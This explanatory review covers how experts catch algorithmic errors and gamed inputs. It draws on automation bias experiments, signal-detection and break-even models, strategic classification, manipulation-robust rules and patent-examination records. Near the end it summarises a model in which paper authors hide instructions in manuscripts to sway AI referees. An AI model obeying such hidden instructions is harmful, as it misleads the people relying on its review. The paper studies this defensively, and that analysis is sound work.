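# How experts find and correct algorithmic errors and manipulated inputs

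## What it means for an expert to catch an algorithm's error

Many professionals now see an algorithm's output before they make a decision. A patent examiner reads a ranked list of earlier documents, a judge sees a risk score for the defendant, and a radiologist looks at a scan on which software has marked a suspicious area. The expert usually still makes the final decision, and one common reason is that people expect the expert to notice when the output is wrong.

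An algorithmic error is an output (a score, ranking, classification or text) that is wrong by some standard independent of the system. Many institutions must now choose between substitution, where the system decides without an expert, and augmentation, where an expert sees the output and makes the decision. How often experts catch errors matters to this choice. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warned that adding a person to the process does not by itself produce better outcomes.

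In an imaginary call to the child-protection hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a neighbour says that the children next door seem neglected, and a worker must decide whether to send an investigator. A screening tool, which the county introduced in August 2016, gives her a risk score from 1 to 20 based on county records about the family. The score is low because a fault in the database queries has returned zeros where the records hold earlier welfare cases. The tool shows her only the score, but she also has the caller's account and can open the records herself. The fault was real, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined the decisions that workers made while it lasted.

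### Detection and correction

Suppose the worker rightly sends an investigator. The county's files will show that she made a good decision despite a bad score, but not how she reached it. She may have opened the family's records, seen the earlier cases and realised that the score could not have taken them into account. That would be detection, which means recognising that a particular output is wrong. Or the caller's description may have alarmed her so much that she would have sent someone whatever the score was. That would be correction without detection, because she made the right decision without knowing that the score was wrong.

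De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether workers noticed the tool's fault. Workers always had access to the call and the correct records, which is enough to explain their good decisions. The tool showed only a score, not the values behind it. If it had shown those values, workers might have spotted the fault, or they might have trusted the values and stopped looking at the records.

An override, a decision that departs from the system's recommendation, does not prove that the worker thought the output was mistaken. A worker may accept that the score fairly measures one kind of risk and still override the recommendation because of what the caller said, or because someone investigated the family last month.

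Good outcomes don't prove that an expert caught an algorithm's errors. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment that gave some child-protection workers a risk score, found that children came to less harm where workers had the score. Yet the workers did not investigate high-scoring children more often than before. The improvement therefore did not come from high scores prompting more investigations, which the outcome data alone could not have shown.

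A person may also notice an error but be unable to correct it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides human oversight into monitoring, which depends on what the overseer can know, and intervention, which depends on what the overseer has the power, skill and resources to change. In Allegheny County, a worker who believed that one of the highest scores was too high still needed a supervisor's approval to turn the call away.

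The distinction hardly matters for the family on the current call, but it does matter for later families. A worker who corrects for a fault without detecting it has nothing to report to the people who maintain the database, so the fault keeps producing low scores.

### The four outcomes of a review

Whatever goes on in the reviewer's head, each review ends in one of four ways.

| | The output is wrong | The output is correct |
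|---|---|---|
| **The reviewer rejects it** | Error rejected (a hit) | Correct output rejected (a false alarm) |
| **The reviewer accepts it** | Error accepted (a miss) | Correct output accepted |

Two rates summarise the table: the hit rate, which is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct outputs the reviewer rejects. Neither means much alone, since a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect hit rate.

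Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose treating error detection as a problem in signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that deals with telling a faint signal from noise. The theory separates sensitivity, how well a person can tell wrong outputs from correct ones, from response bias, how readily the person reports an error on given evidence. In the standard version of the model, with hit rate H, false-alarm rate F, and z for the function that turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve,

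sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F), and response bias c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

An invented example shows why the separation matters. A system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. One reviewer rejects 80 of the wrong outputs and 90 of the 900 correct ones, so H is 80%, F is 10% and d′ is about 2.1. A second reviewer rejects 95 of the wrong outputs and about 285 of the correct ones, which gives the same d′. She catches more errors because she rejects outputs more readily, not because she is better at telling good outputs from bad. Whether her readiness to reject is useful depends on how common errors are and how serious each kind of mistake is.

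A suspicious reviewer will also score some hits by luck. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which the overseers are language models, therefore adds a stricter count, the "right-reason hit", which requires the overseer to name the criterion that the output violated. This is much closer to detection than rejection alone. Rejecting an error also doesn't always correct it. When there are only two options, rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one, but an expert who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one.

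Researchers disagree on which event to call a hit, so published rates need careful reading. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) defines the hit rate as the probability of accepting correct advice and the false-alarm rate as the probability of accepting incorrect advice, which is a miss in the table above. It also counts only cases where the person initially disagreed with the machine, so its figures are not comparable with rates over all cases, even after subtracting them from 100%.

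Filling in the table requires knowing which outputs were wrong, and that is hard to determine for forecasts. If a family's true risk is one in twenty, a low score is correct even if the predicted outcome occurs. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish diagnostic tasks, where a person could in principle know the answer now, from prognostic tasks, where any forecaster, human or machine, will sometimes be wrong. They could identify a hotline score as wrong only because they could recalculate it from corrected inputs. This comparison reveals the database fault but not a defect in the model itself, because the recalculated score would have the same defect.

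### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Reviewers can err by relying on the system too much or too little. Psychologists have a name for each error and a set of experiments that first established it.

Automation bias means following a system's output despite available information that shows it is wrong. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on several years of work with Kathleen Mosier, the psychologist Linda Skitka divides the resulting errors into two kinds. An error of omission happens when people miss a problem because the automated aid failed to flag it, as when the hotline worker lets the call go because the score is low. An error of commission happens when people follow the aid's recommendation without checking it against other information, or in spite of that information. A colleague who sends an investigator to a family solely because of a mistakenly high score makes this kind of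 error.

In her main experiment, 80 students used a simplified flight simulator. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed buttons as their aircraft passed points on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could be wrong, but assured them that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Six other times, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed these instructions 3.92 times on average, and only one student never followed them.

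Students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for those without it, so the aid was worth having in that task even though it introduced new errors. They also underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%.

The students who obeyed the computer may have seen the gauges and discounted them, or they may never have looked. Skitka tested this with written scenarios, in one of which a flight computer reports a fire in one engine while the gauges point to the other. The text gave 70 students both readings and stated how reliable each source was. They showed no preference for the computer and mostly chose whichever source was more reliable. This suggests that those who obeyed had not looked at the gauges. However, choosing on paper is very different from working in a cockpit, and the participants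 in both studies were students with no professional experience to draw on.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which people discount a system's output even though it is more accurate than the alternative. The term and the central finding come from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first of its five studies, 361 people acted as admissions officers and forecast how well real business students had done on their course. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and learned the true results, some made 15 forecasts of their own, some did both, and some did neither. All then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

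The model was more accurate than the participants. Its forecasts correlated with the outcomes at 0.53, compared with 0.16 for theirs. But people who had seen the model forecast, and therefore make errors, chose it less often than people who had not. Across the five studies, 83% of participants who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model outperform the human forecaster, yet they were still among the least likely to choose it. Seeing the human forecaster make errors, which were usually larger, had no comparable effect on the choice.

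Participants in that study chose a method for all ten rounds at once, before seeing any of its outputs for those rounds. Dietvorst and colleagues thus measured a general willingness to use the model, not whether people could pick out its bad forecasts. General distrust raises both the hit rate and the false alarm rate, while general deference lowers both. But people who follow the system because they have stopped looking at anything else have also lost sensitivity, and telling them to be more sceptical will not restore it unless it also gets them to check the gauges again.

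### Where the errors come from

A model can produce a wrong output because its designers chose a poor target for it to predict, or trained it on records that misrepresent the people it now scores. Such errors tend to recur in similar cases, so an experienced user has some chance of learning the pattern.

Errors can also come from a faulty data feed, even when the model is sound, as on the hotline. The expert's best protection is then another source for the same facts. The county's workers could consult the records and the call, but a reviewer who sees only the system's inputs has much less evidence to check them against.

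The remaining case is a manipulated input, which is information that an interested party has altered, added or withheld to make the system's output wrong. A patent applicant, for example, might describe a familiar device in unfamiliar words so that a text search misses the prior art, the earlier patents and publications that the patent office uses to judge novelty. This can happen even when the software and the data feed both work as intended.

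Manipulation differs from an ordinary fault in more than motive. A broken query affects files regardless of who benefits. A manipulator picks the cases where a wrong output helps them and the features that the system handles badly, so the system's average accuracy on past cases is a poor guide to its accuracy on these. The manipulator also responds to repairs. Fixing a broken query removes the fault, but when engineers program a search engine to recognise one evasive phrase, applicants have a reason to find another. Reviewers' knowledge of past tricks becomes outdated in the same way. A manipulator who knows that an expert will check the output may also try to deceive the expert.

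*Machine Learning and Human Capital Complementarities* (Choudhury, Starr and Agarwal, 2020) describes input incompleteness, in which the input lacks information needed for a correct output. The omission may be strategic, as when an applicant leaves out a revealing document, or accidental, as with the hotline's zeros. It can also be part of the system's design, since the county's score does not include the caller's words. Some manipulation instead adds false material, as a forger might. But when the input is incomplete, an expert may have the missing information. This is private information, meaning relevant information that the expert has and the system lacks. Choudhury and colleagues argue that expertise in the field helps users fill the gap.

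### What each kind of evidence can measure

No single kind of study answers every question about expert review. Theory can establish the break-even condition, which is how good a reviewer must be for a human check to improve on the system alone, but not whether actual reviewers are that good. Office records, such as a patent office's files, show how large numbers of applicants and examiners behave in real work. But these records seldom identify which outputs were wrong, and researchers cannot calculate a hit rate without that information.

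Real errors that come to light afterwards give researchers a standard for judging whether experts caught them. The hotline study involved trained workers and real families, and the researchers had a list of the scores that the tool should have shown. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that they studied the errors after the event and could not vary anything, so they can only suggest why the workers did as well as they did.

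More often, researchers have no list of errors and judge overrides by what happened next. This can show whether departing from the recommendation led to better results on average, but researchers can't observe what would have happened under the other decision. If a court detains a defendant, no one learns whether he would have offended on release. Researchers therefore miss some of the wrong overrides and some of the right ones.

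A researcher who plants errors knows the truth about every output, and can fill all four cells of the table and assign conditions at random. But the method is rarely used outside the laboratory, because there it could harm real people. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) call it ethically impermissible to favour some college applicants and disadvantage others by deliberately choosing which score officers see. Instead, for 19,545 real applications, they chose at random between the scores of two models. The models were similarly accurate but placed more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Which score officers saw made little difference to admission. The study tests whether the scores influence officers, and Lee and colleagues do not claim to measure whether officers can catch errors. Neither score counts as an error,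 because there is no agreed right answer for an applicant.

Experiments also tend not to account for how reviewers change as they use a system. They may come to trust it more, grow weary of its alerts, or get better at judging when to rely on it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. A person's hit rate in a one-hour session may therefore be a poor guide to their hit rate after a year in the job.

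Experiments with tampered inputs share the strengths of the planted-error design, and they are the only ones that directly test whether experts notice a doctored image or document. Their results depend on which kinds of tampering the researchers thought of. The set of forgeries is also fixed, whereas an applicant with money at stake would adapt once reviewers learned to recognise them.

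## When a human check improves on the algorithm: the theory

A reviewer changes a decision only when she rejects the algorithm's output. If the output was wrong, she may correct the error, but if it was right, she usually introduces one. The value of the check depends on how many errors she corrects, how many she introduces and what her time costs.

### The break-even condition

Suppose that a system's output is wrong in a share p of cases, and that each wrong decision costs L. Without a reviewer, the average loss per case is pL. Now add a reviewer with hit rate h and false-alarm rate f, whose time costs c per case. To keep things simple, let there be only two options, so that rejecting one means choosing the other. The reviewer leaves p(1 − h) errors in place and adds (1 − p)f new ones, so the average loss becomes

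[p(1 − h) + (1 − p)f]·L + c.

Review pays when this is smaller than pL, which simplifies to

p·h·L − (1 − p)·f·L > c.

The first term is the value gained from the errors the reviewer repairs, and the second is the value lost from the correct outputs she spoils. The example below shows the results over 1,000 cases when a reviewer rejects 60% of wrong outputs and 5% of correct ones.

| System's error rate | Wrong outputs | Errors repaired | Correct outputs spoiled | Wrong decisions after review |
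|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 60 | 45 | 85 |
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 47.5 | 67.5 |
| 1% | 10 | 6 | 49.5 | 53.5 |

With the weakest system, the reviewer reduces the number of wrong decisions per 1,000 cases from 100 to 85. With a system that errs half as often, she increases it from 50 to about 68. Her skill is the same in both cases, but the better system leaves her fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to wrongly change. If her time is free, she breaks even when the system's error rate is p = f/(f + h), about 7.7% here. If her time costs money, the break-even error rate is higher. At an error rate of 10%, she prevents a net 15 wrong decisions per 1,000 cases, so if a wrong decision costs £1,000, each review must cost less than £15.

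The reviewer can limit the damage by rejecting outputs less readily. With the same sensitivity (d′ of about 1.9), she could reject only 1% of correct outputs and would then catch about a third of the wrong ones. At an error rate of 5%, she would repair about 17 decisions in every 1,000 and spoil about 10, so her check would again do more good than harm, even though she caught fewer errors. But she would have to know how rarely the system errs, and at an error rate of 1% even this cautious approach would do harm. An institution can also send her only the cases where errors are most likely, which raises p for the cases she sees.

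The condition also assumes that rejecting a wrong output leads to the right decision, which it may not when there are more than two options. If she finds the right answer for only 75% of the errors she rejects, then at an error rate of 10% she corrects 45 decisions and turns 45 correct ones wrong, so her check no longer has a net benefit.

Finally, the condition treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but one is often worse than the other. Suppose a hotline worker reviews only low scores. If she accepts a wrong one, a child may stay in danger, whereas if she rejects a correct one, an investigator visits a family needlessly. If the first mistake is twice as bad as the second, her 30 repairs at an error rate of 5% count as 60, which outweighs the 47.5 needless visits.

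A forecast can't show how much worse the first mistake is. The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb (2019), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish prediction, which fills in missing information, from judgement, which means working out what each outcome is worth. An expert may accept the algorithm's prediction but override it because she weighs the outcomes differently from whoever set the threshold. Her override would still count against her in a tally of false alarms.

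### Private information and shared errors

A reviewer who judges every case afresh and always follows her own view has in effect replaced the system. Suppose she is right 90% of the time, whether or not the system is right. With two options, she rejects 90% of the system's wrong outputs and 10% of its correct ones. Her review therefore reduces errors only if the system is wrong in more than 10% of cases, meaning that she is more accurate than it is. To improve on a system that is more accurate than she is, she must be able to tell when her own evidence is strong enough to overrule it.

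Private information can give her that evidence. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, mention a hiring manager who can observe things about an applicant that are not on the CV, and a driver who copes better than the software with an unusual street layout around construction work. The hotline worker who found earlier welfare cases in the records also had private information. A decisive fact lets an expert reject wrong outputs without rejecting many correct ones, so it raises h and barely affects f. A vague impression from an interview is also private information, but it may lead her to reject more correct outputs as well as more wrong ones.

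A human check is also more useful if the expert tends to err on different cases from the system. Suppose a patent applicant calls a screw a "helically ridged retaining member". An examiner who doesn't recognise the device from the description will see nothing wrong when the search misses the earlier patents on screws. An examiner who knows the trade has knowledge that doesn't come from the text, and so may realise that the device is a screw and search again under the usual name.

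The earlier result can reverse when the reviewer and the system make the same errors. Suppose half of the system's errors come from text that also misleads the reviewer. She catches none of these and still catches 60% of the rest, so her overall hit rate falls to 30%. At a system error rate of 10%, she now repairs 30 decisions and spoils 45. An institution that had measured her skill on ordinary errors would wrongly expect her to help.

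### Why a better system weakens the reason to check

So far we have treated the reviewer's hit rate as fixed. But checking takes effort, and that effort brings less reward as the system improves.

Athey and colleagues model an organisation that must give the final decision to either an employee or an AI. Both try to find out what several projects are worth. The AI succeeds with probability E at no extra cost, while the employee succeeds with a probability e that rises with her effort. Whichever doesn't make the decision can report its findings to the other. The employee's favourite project is worth b to her, but it brings the organisation only a share α of what the best project for it would.

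When the AI has the final say, the employee's findings matter only if the AI has found nothing, which happens with probability 1 − E. She works until the burden of a little more effort would outweigh what it adds to (1 − E)b times her chance of success, so she works less as E rises. If she has the final say, she works harder, because her own findings come first. A better AI still weakens her motive, since she can fall back on its recommendation. The economists compare this to falling asleep at the wheel, and in one experiment recruiters put in less effort when they had a better system.

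One of the paper's simple cost functions illustrates how large the effect could be. If the AI decides, the employee's effort is e = 1 − E, where E is the AI's probability of success, and the organisation receives a share E + α(1 − E)² of the best project's value. When α is 0.9, the organisation gets 0.90 without an AI. With an AI that succeeds 44% of the time, it gets about 0.72, because the employee cuts her effort by 44%. The AI has to succeed about 89% of the time before the organisation is better off than without it.

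Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may benefit from limiting the AI's reliability, or even from using a biased AI whose choices the employee dislikes enough to do her own research. But if E is at least as large as α, the AI should have the final say however hard the employee would work. These results depend on how strongly people respond to incentives, which the model takes as given. In the basic version, the AI either finds the best project or finds nothing, so the employee only has to fill the gaps and never has to recognise a false answer. Recognising one is harder, because a false answer gives no signal that more work is needed.

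Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, study false answers directly. In their model, a worker either does a task herself or hands it to an AI and chooses how hard to check the result. What she gains from checking, which they call the verification surplus, is

(AI's error rate) × (chance of detecting an error) × (gain from redoing the task) − (cost of checking).

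This resembles the break-even condition, but the model has no false alarms, so checking can waste the worker's time but can't spoil a correct output. The model also assumes that her redone work is independent of the AI's answer, which rules out the shared errors described above. Both assumptions may make review look better than it is. The model's main addition is that the worker chooses her own hit rate based on how she weighs success, failure and effort, and her employer may weigh them differently.

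The paper's illustrative values show how a better AI can then make the work worse. The worker's payoff is 8 for a success and −6 for a failure, a difference of 14. Working alone, she succeeds 75% of the time. Suppose the task takes 2.5 units of effort, and she is so poor at spotting the AI's errors that checking is never worth the effort. If the AI is right 50% of the time, delegating saves her 2.5 in effort but lowers her expected payoff by 14 × (0.75 − 0.50) = 3.5, so she does the task herself. If an improved AI is right 65% of the time, delegating lowers her expected payoff by only 14 × (0.75 − 0.65) = 1.4, so she hands over the whole task. The task now succeeds 65% of the time, down from 75% before the improvement.

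The worker is unbiased and weighs her own interests correctly. She also switches suddenly between delegating nothing and delegating everything, because her gain is proportional to the share of work she delegates. A worker who is good at finding errors may instead delegate and check, and both she and her employer can gain. Huang and colleagues therefore expect AI to widen the gap between workers who check well and those who check badly.

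*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that these pressures will grow. Computing power and accumulated knowledge make automation cheaper, while verification becomes more expensive because experts are scarce and the results of a decision may take a long time to appear. Institutions then have a reason to deploy systems without checking them, and undetected errors accumulate. In the break-even condition, the higher cost of verification raises c. A high c is a good reason to drop the review only if errors are known to do little harm, and slow feedback makes that harm, L, hard to measure.

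### Applicants who learn the rule

The error rate p can also change when the people being assessed can alter the input. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) describe this problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury designs a classifier and wants to classify Contestant according to his original input. Contestant knows something about the classifier and may change his input before he is classified, but he does so only if the better result is worth the effort or expense.

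A lender might approve everyone who scores at least 50 on some measure of phone use. If approval is worth 10 to an applicant and each extra point costs him 1, everyone who starts at 40 or above will reach 50. A lender who foresees this can raise the threshold to 60, which only people who started at 50 or above will find worth reaching. This restores the lender's accuracy, but good customers who started below 60 now have to bear the cost of inflating their scores.

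This solution works only because gaining a point is equally hard for everyone. If it is half as hard for some applicants, they can raise their scores by 20 points, and those who started at 40 will pass the higher threshold too. Then no single threshold separates the applicants by their original scores.

Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods for building a classifier close to the best possible one for certain kinds of cost. They also showed that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance in a reasonable time. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient method can even be sure of finding a rule that small adjustments wouldn't improve. These results concern the hardest cases, so a designer may still find a good rule for a particular office and its applicants.

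A more immediate difficulty is that institutions usually estimate p using cases from before people adapted to the system. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) point out in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* that standard methods assume a stable relationship between behaviour and the outcome of interest, but that using the resulting rule gives people a reason to change their behaviour. For example, a feature that used to identify good borrowers may then identify people who have learned about the lender's rule.

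Suppose an office tests a system, finds an error rate of 5%, and dismisses the reviewer from the earlier example because she spoils more decisions than she repairs. Applicants then learn to manipulate the system and succeed in 100 of every 1,000 cases, on top of the 50 ordinary errors. If she could catch 60% of the manipulated cases, she would now repair 90 decisions and spoil about 43, so the office would do better with her. If she could catch only 10% of them, she would repair 40 and spoil about 43, which is still slightly harmful. To decide whether to use her, the office needs to know both the new error rate and how well she detects manipulation.

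### Secrecy, robust rules and expert review

Many institutions respond to gaming by keeping the decision rule secret and retraining the system as behaviour changes. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) object in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that secrecy conflicts with demands to explain automated decisions, and that people may work out the rule anyway. Retraining may never settle on a stable rule, since each new version corrects only for the last round of gaming.

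Their alternative is to measure how easily people can change each kind of behaviour and design the rule to account for those changes. In the one-feature version of their model, a person whose natural behaviour is x changes it to x + β/k, where β is the rule's weight on that behaviour and k measures how hard the behaviour is to change. A standard method finds the weights that best predict the outcome from x, while the robust method finds those that best predict it from x + β/k, the behaviour that the rule will receive as input.

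Björkegren and colleagues tested this with an app, modelled on digital lending apps, that recorded how people in Nairobi used their phones. Their baseline data cover more than 1,500 people. In some weeks participants had no reason to change their behaviour, and in others the app paid them for one behaviour, such as making calls or sending texts. Their responses showed how hard each behaviour was to change. Sending texts was among the easiest, and receiving calls was much harder because it depends on other people.

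In the last phase, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app "guessed" that they were, for example, high earners. The researchers randomly assigned a standard or a robust rule, and randomly decided whether to show participants the formula. The researchers could check the guesses against participants' descriptions of themselves in an initial survey.

The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) gives the income rules from the final estimates. The standard rule deducts about half a cent for each text sent, which, given the estimated costs, is enough to make a typical person send about 14 fewer texts a week. The robust rule deducts a tenth of a cent, enough for about three fewer, and relies more on behaviour that is harder to fake.

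Robust rules were more accurate on average once people had an incentive to game them. Showing participants the formula reduced the performance of standard rules by 23%, but that of robust rules by only 9.3%. Robust rules seem to be only slightly less accurate than standard ones when the formula stays secret. For income, the researchers' model predicts a typical error of $3.57 for the standard rule and $3.58 for the robust one if the formula is secret, and $3.88 and $3.59 if it is disclosed. But the phone data explained only about 3% of the differences in income, so the experiment is evidence about how rules withstand gaming, not about whether to lend money on this basis.

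The experiment also gives some support for keeping the formula secret. Across all the rules, 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the rewarded direction when participants saw the formula, compared with 39% when they did not. But the researchers made sure that nobody who had seen the formula for a trait later faced a secret rule for the same trait. Real borrowers can apply repeatedly and share what they learn, so secrecy would probably protect a lender for less time than these figures suggest.

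The designer of a robust rule may also be tempted to abandon it. Frankel and Kartik, in *Improving Information*, explain that a designer can get better information by "flattening" the rule, which means giving less weight to data that people can manipulate. People then manipulate the data less, so the data become more informative. The designer would then do better in the short run by giving the data more weight again, but this would restart the manipulation. Flattening therefore works only if the designer can commit to it.

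Expert review can compensate for a weakness that secrecy and robust rules share. With either one, the system still decides from the features it already reads, and a robust rule protects only against manipulation whose cost someone has estimated. An expert can consult another source or recognise a trick that nobody anticipated. But she is slower and more expensive, and she may be reading the same misleading text as the system.

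Review may also discourage people from manipulating the input at all, a benefit that the break-even condition leaves out. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) counts the risk of an audit among the remedies for gaming. Suppose a successful forgery is worth 10 to an applicant and costs 2 to make. If experts audit 20% of cases and catch 60% of the forgeries they see, a forger has a 12% chance of being caught. Refusing only the applicants who are caught won't deter anyone, since forging still brings an expected 8.8 for a cost of 2. Deterrence would require an additional penalty of more than about 57, almost six times the value of a successful forgery. If the experts caught 90% of the forgeries they saw, a penalty of about 34 would be enough.

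Experts still need an incentive to check an algorithm's work. *Can Author Manipulation of AI Referees be Welfare Improving?* models academic referees who can delegate their reviews to an AI, and authors who can hide instructions in a paper to get a favourable review. If AI reviews are cheap, referees may delegate all their work, and if the AI is also poor, the market for papers collapses. A moderate chance of detection can help, because only authors of weak papers then risk hiding instructions. A detected attempt is therefore evidence that the paper is weak, and referees respond by reading some papers themselves. The threat of manipulation restores some of the referees' incentive to read, but only when the AI is poor and the chance of detection is moderate.

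## Patent office records: how applicants write and how examiners search

A patent office starts its search from text the applicant wrote, and the applicant benefits if the search misses something. Records from the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) therefore show how people with a stake in the result shape the input to a search and how experts respond, but the records seldom show what the applicant knew.

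### What the examiner has to find

A patent application describes an invention, usually with drawings, and ends with numbered claims. Each claim is a single sentence listing the invention's elements. The claims define the limits of the patent, which generally lets its owner stop others from making or using the invention for up to 20 years.

Suppose an applicant claims a shelf bracket, a screw that holds it to the wall, and a rubber sleeve around the screw that absorbs vibration. If one earlier document describes all three together, the claim lacks novelty. If one patent describes the bracket and screw, and another describes rubber sleeves on the screws of car engines, the claim is novel, but the examiner can still reject it as obvious if a person of ordinary skill in the field would have had reason to combine the two.

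She sends her objections to the applicant in a letter called an office action, and he can argue with her or amend the claims. If she has found the car-engine patent, he may have to limit his claim to a sleeve of some unusual shape, and competitors can go on using ordinary ones. If she has missed it, he may get a patent covering every rubber sleeve on a shelf bracket. American courts presume the patent is valid, so a competitor who later discovers the missing document has to pay for a legal challenge and prove the office was wrong.

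An applicant can make an earlier document describing a similar sleeve harder to find by calling the sleeve in the new application an "annular compliance element". American law lets applicants define their own terms, although an examiner can reject a claim whose meaning is unclear. The applicant can also hide the earlier document among hundreds of other references sent to the patent office, or leave it out.

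Applicants must tell the office about any document they know to be material to whether they deserve the patent, but they have no duty to search for one. Courts can refuse to enforce a patent if the applicant deliberately deceived the office. An applicant who never searched is therefore safer than one who found a relevant document and withheld it, even though the document is missing from the file in both cases.

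### Missing references

In 2001 the USPTO began marking which of a patent's references the examiner had added. Juan Alcácer and Michelle Gittelman used these marks in *Patent Citations as a Measure of Knowledge Flows* (2006) and found that examiners had added two-thirds of the citations on the average patent, and all of them on 40% of patents.

Examiners find a great deal that applicants don't give them, but the figures include applicants who had never heard of the earlier patent and others who knew of it and reasonably thought it irrelevant. In a later paper with Bhaven Sampat (2009), Alcácer and Gittelman found that differences between firms explained most of the variation in the examiners' share, and that the share was highest for foreign applicants. Company policy and habits formed in other countries' patent systems could explain this without any concealment, although a company may also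 have a policy of not searching for earlier patents.

Ryan Lampe's *Strategic Citation* (2012) came closer to distinguishing applicants who hid relevant patents from those who didn't know about them. Lampe looked for patents that an examiner added to an application but the applicant had cited in an earlier one, which is good evidence that the applicant knew about them. He estimated that applicants withheld between 21% and 33% of relevant citations.

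Even this doesn't fully establish intent. The "applicant" is often a large company, and the engineer and lawyer who cited a patent five years ago may have had nothing to do with the new application. Or the people who prepared the new application may have known about the patent and judged, wrongly but honestly, that it was irrelevant to the new invention. Lampe's method identifies what the company once knew, but the inference that it deliberately withheld the citation rests on its motive to do so.

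In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed a random sample of examiners. Many reported that unclear applications made it harder to search for prior art. Examiners are well placed to judge whether an application is hard to search from, but they can't see why it is unclear. The lawyer may have hurried, the translation may be poor, or the applicant may have disguised the invention on purpose.

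*Patent Citations Reexamined* (Kuhn, Younge and Marco, 2020) found that a small minority of applications now produce a large majority of all citations, and that cited patents have become less similar to the patents that cite them. Applicants could be padding their citations to hide an important reference, but the pattern is also consistent with cautious lawyers citing everything, because the law punishes leaving out a material document but not including a useless one.

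The harm done by a missing reference also depends on how examiners use the references they get. Cotropia, Lemley and Sampat (2013), in *Do Applicant Patent Citations Matter?*, went through the files of more than a thousand applications and found that when examiners rejected a claim, they relied almost entirely on documents they had found themselves rather than on the applicant's references.

This has at least two possible explanations. Examiners may neglect the applicant's list because they trust their own searches more or lack the time to read it. Or the listed documents may give little reason to reject the claims because the lawyer drafted the claims to avoid them. In either case, examiners rely mainly on their own searches, so an applicant gains more by misleading those searches than by shortening the list.

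### New words and outside knowledge

Choudhury and colleagues, who proposed the idea of input incompleteness, checked the patent office's records for signs of it in applicants' language and examiners' searches. Their first study of these records examined 949 patents from one subclass, a narrow category in the office's classification of technology, and looked for words new to that subclass.

Patent applicants keep introducing new words even as a field matures. After 15 years, about 80% of patents still contained one. New words cause problems for any search that matches words, and they may also cause problems for a model whose training text predates them.

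However, one new word is a low bar for a document that may run to thousands of words, and a real advance often needs a new name. A new word for an old thing would be evidence of evasion, but finding one requires someone who knows that the "annular compliance element" is a rubber sleeve, which a word count can't show.

The second record study concerned the examiners, who list the queries they ran in search notes in each application's file. Choudhury and colleagues compared 11,050 of these notes with the applications and found that more experienced examiners used more keywords that did not appear in the application.

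An examiner who searches for "grommet" when the application never mentions one is using knowledge from outside the applicant's text, perhaps from an earlier case or her training as an engineer. In theory, this kind of private information can make a human check worthwhile, and the notes show examiners using it in their ordinary work, when no researcher is watching.

Patent office records do not show examiners catching errors. A search note contains the examiner's query but does not record any wrong algorithmic output she rejected, and nobody has a list of the documents each search should have found. We therefore can't tell whether searching for "grommet" led her straight to the closest patent or returned 400 irrelevant ones. Experienced examiners may also receive different applications from beginners or write fuller notes, and either could produce some of the difference between the two groups.

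In a randomised comparison of search tools, Choudhury and colleagues created a case where the right document was known in advance. Researchers need such a case to test whether outside knowledge leads to the right document.

### How much time an examiner has

Even an examiner who knows the right word needs time to search for it. Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, report that an American examiner has about 19 hours on average to read an application, search the prior art, write the office action and deal with the applicant's replies.

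The time an examiner gets for an application depends on the technology and on her grade. Each promotion reduces her time for the same kind of application, until she has about half the time she had as a junior. Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through their promotions to study the effect of having less time. They found that after a promotion examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and that the additional patents were of below-average quality.

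The study compares examiners with their own earlier selves, so the result can't come simply from lenient people winning promotion. But promotion also brings seniority and more independence, so time may not be the only thing that changes. The study measures grants and scrutiny over many applications and doesn't identify which patents were mistakes.

Together with the search notes, this finding complicates the case for relying on experienced staff. An examiner learns more search terms as she gains experience, but the office also gives her less time. It may be getting less from her knowledge than it could, because it expects her to finish before she would try a third or fourth term.

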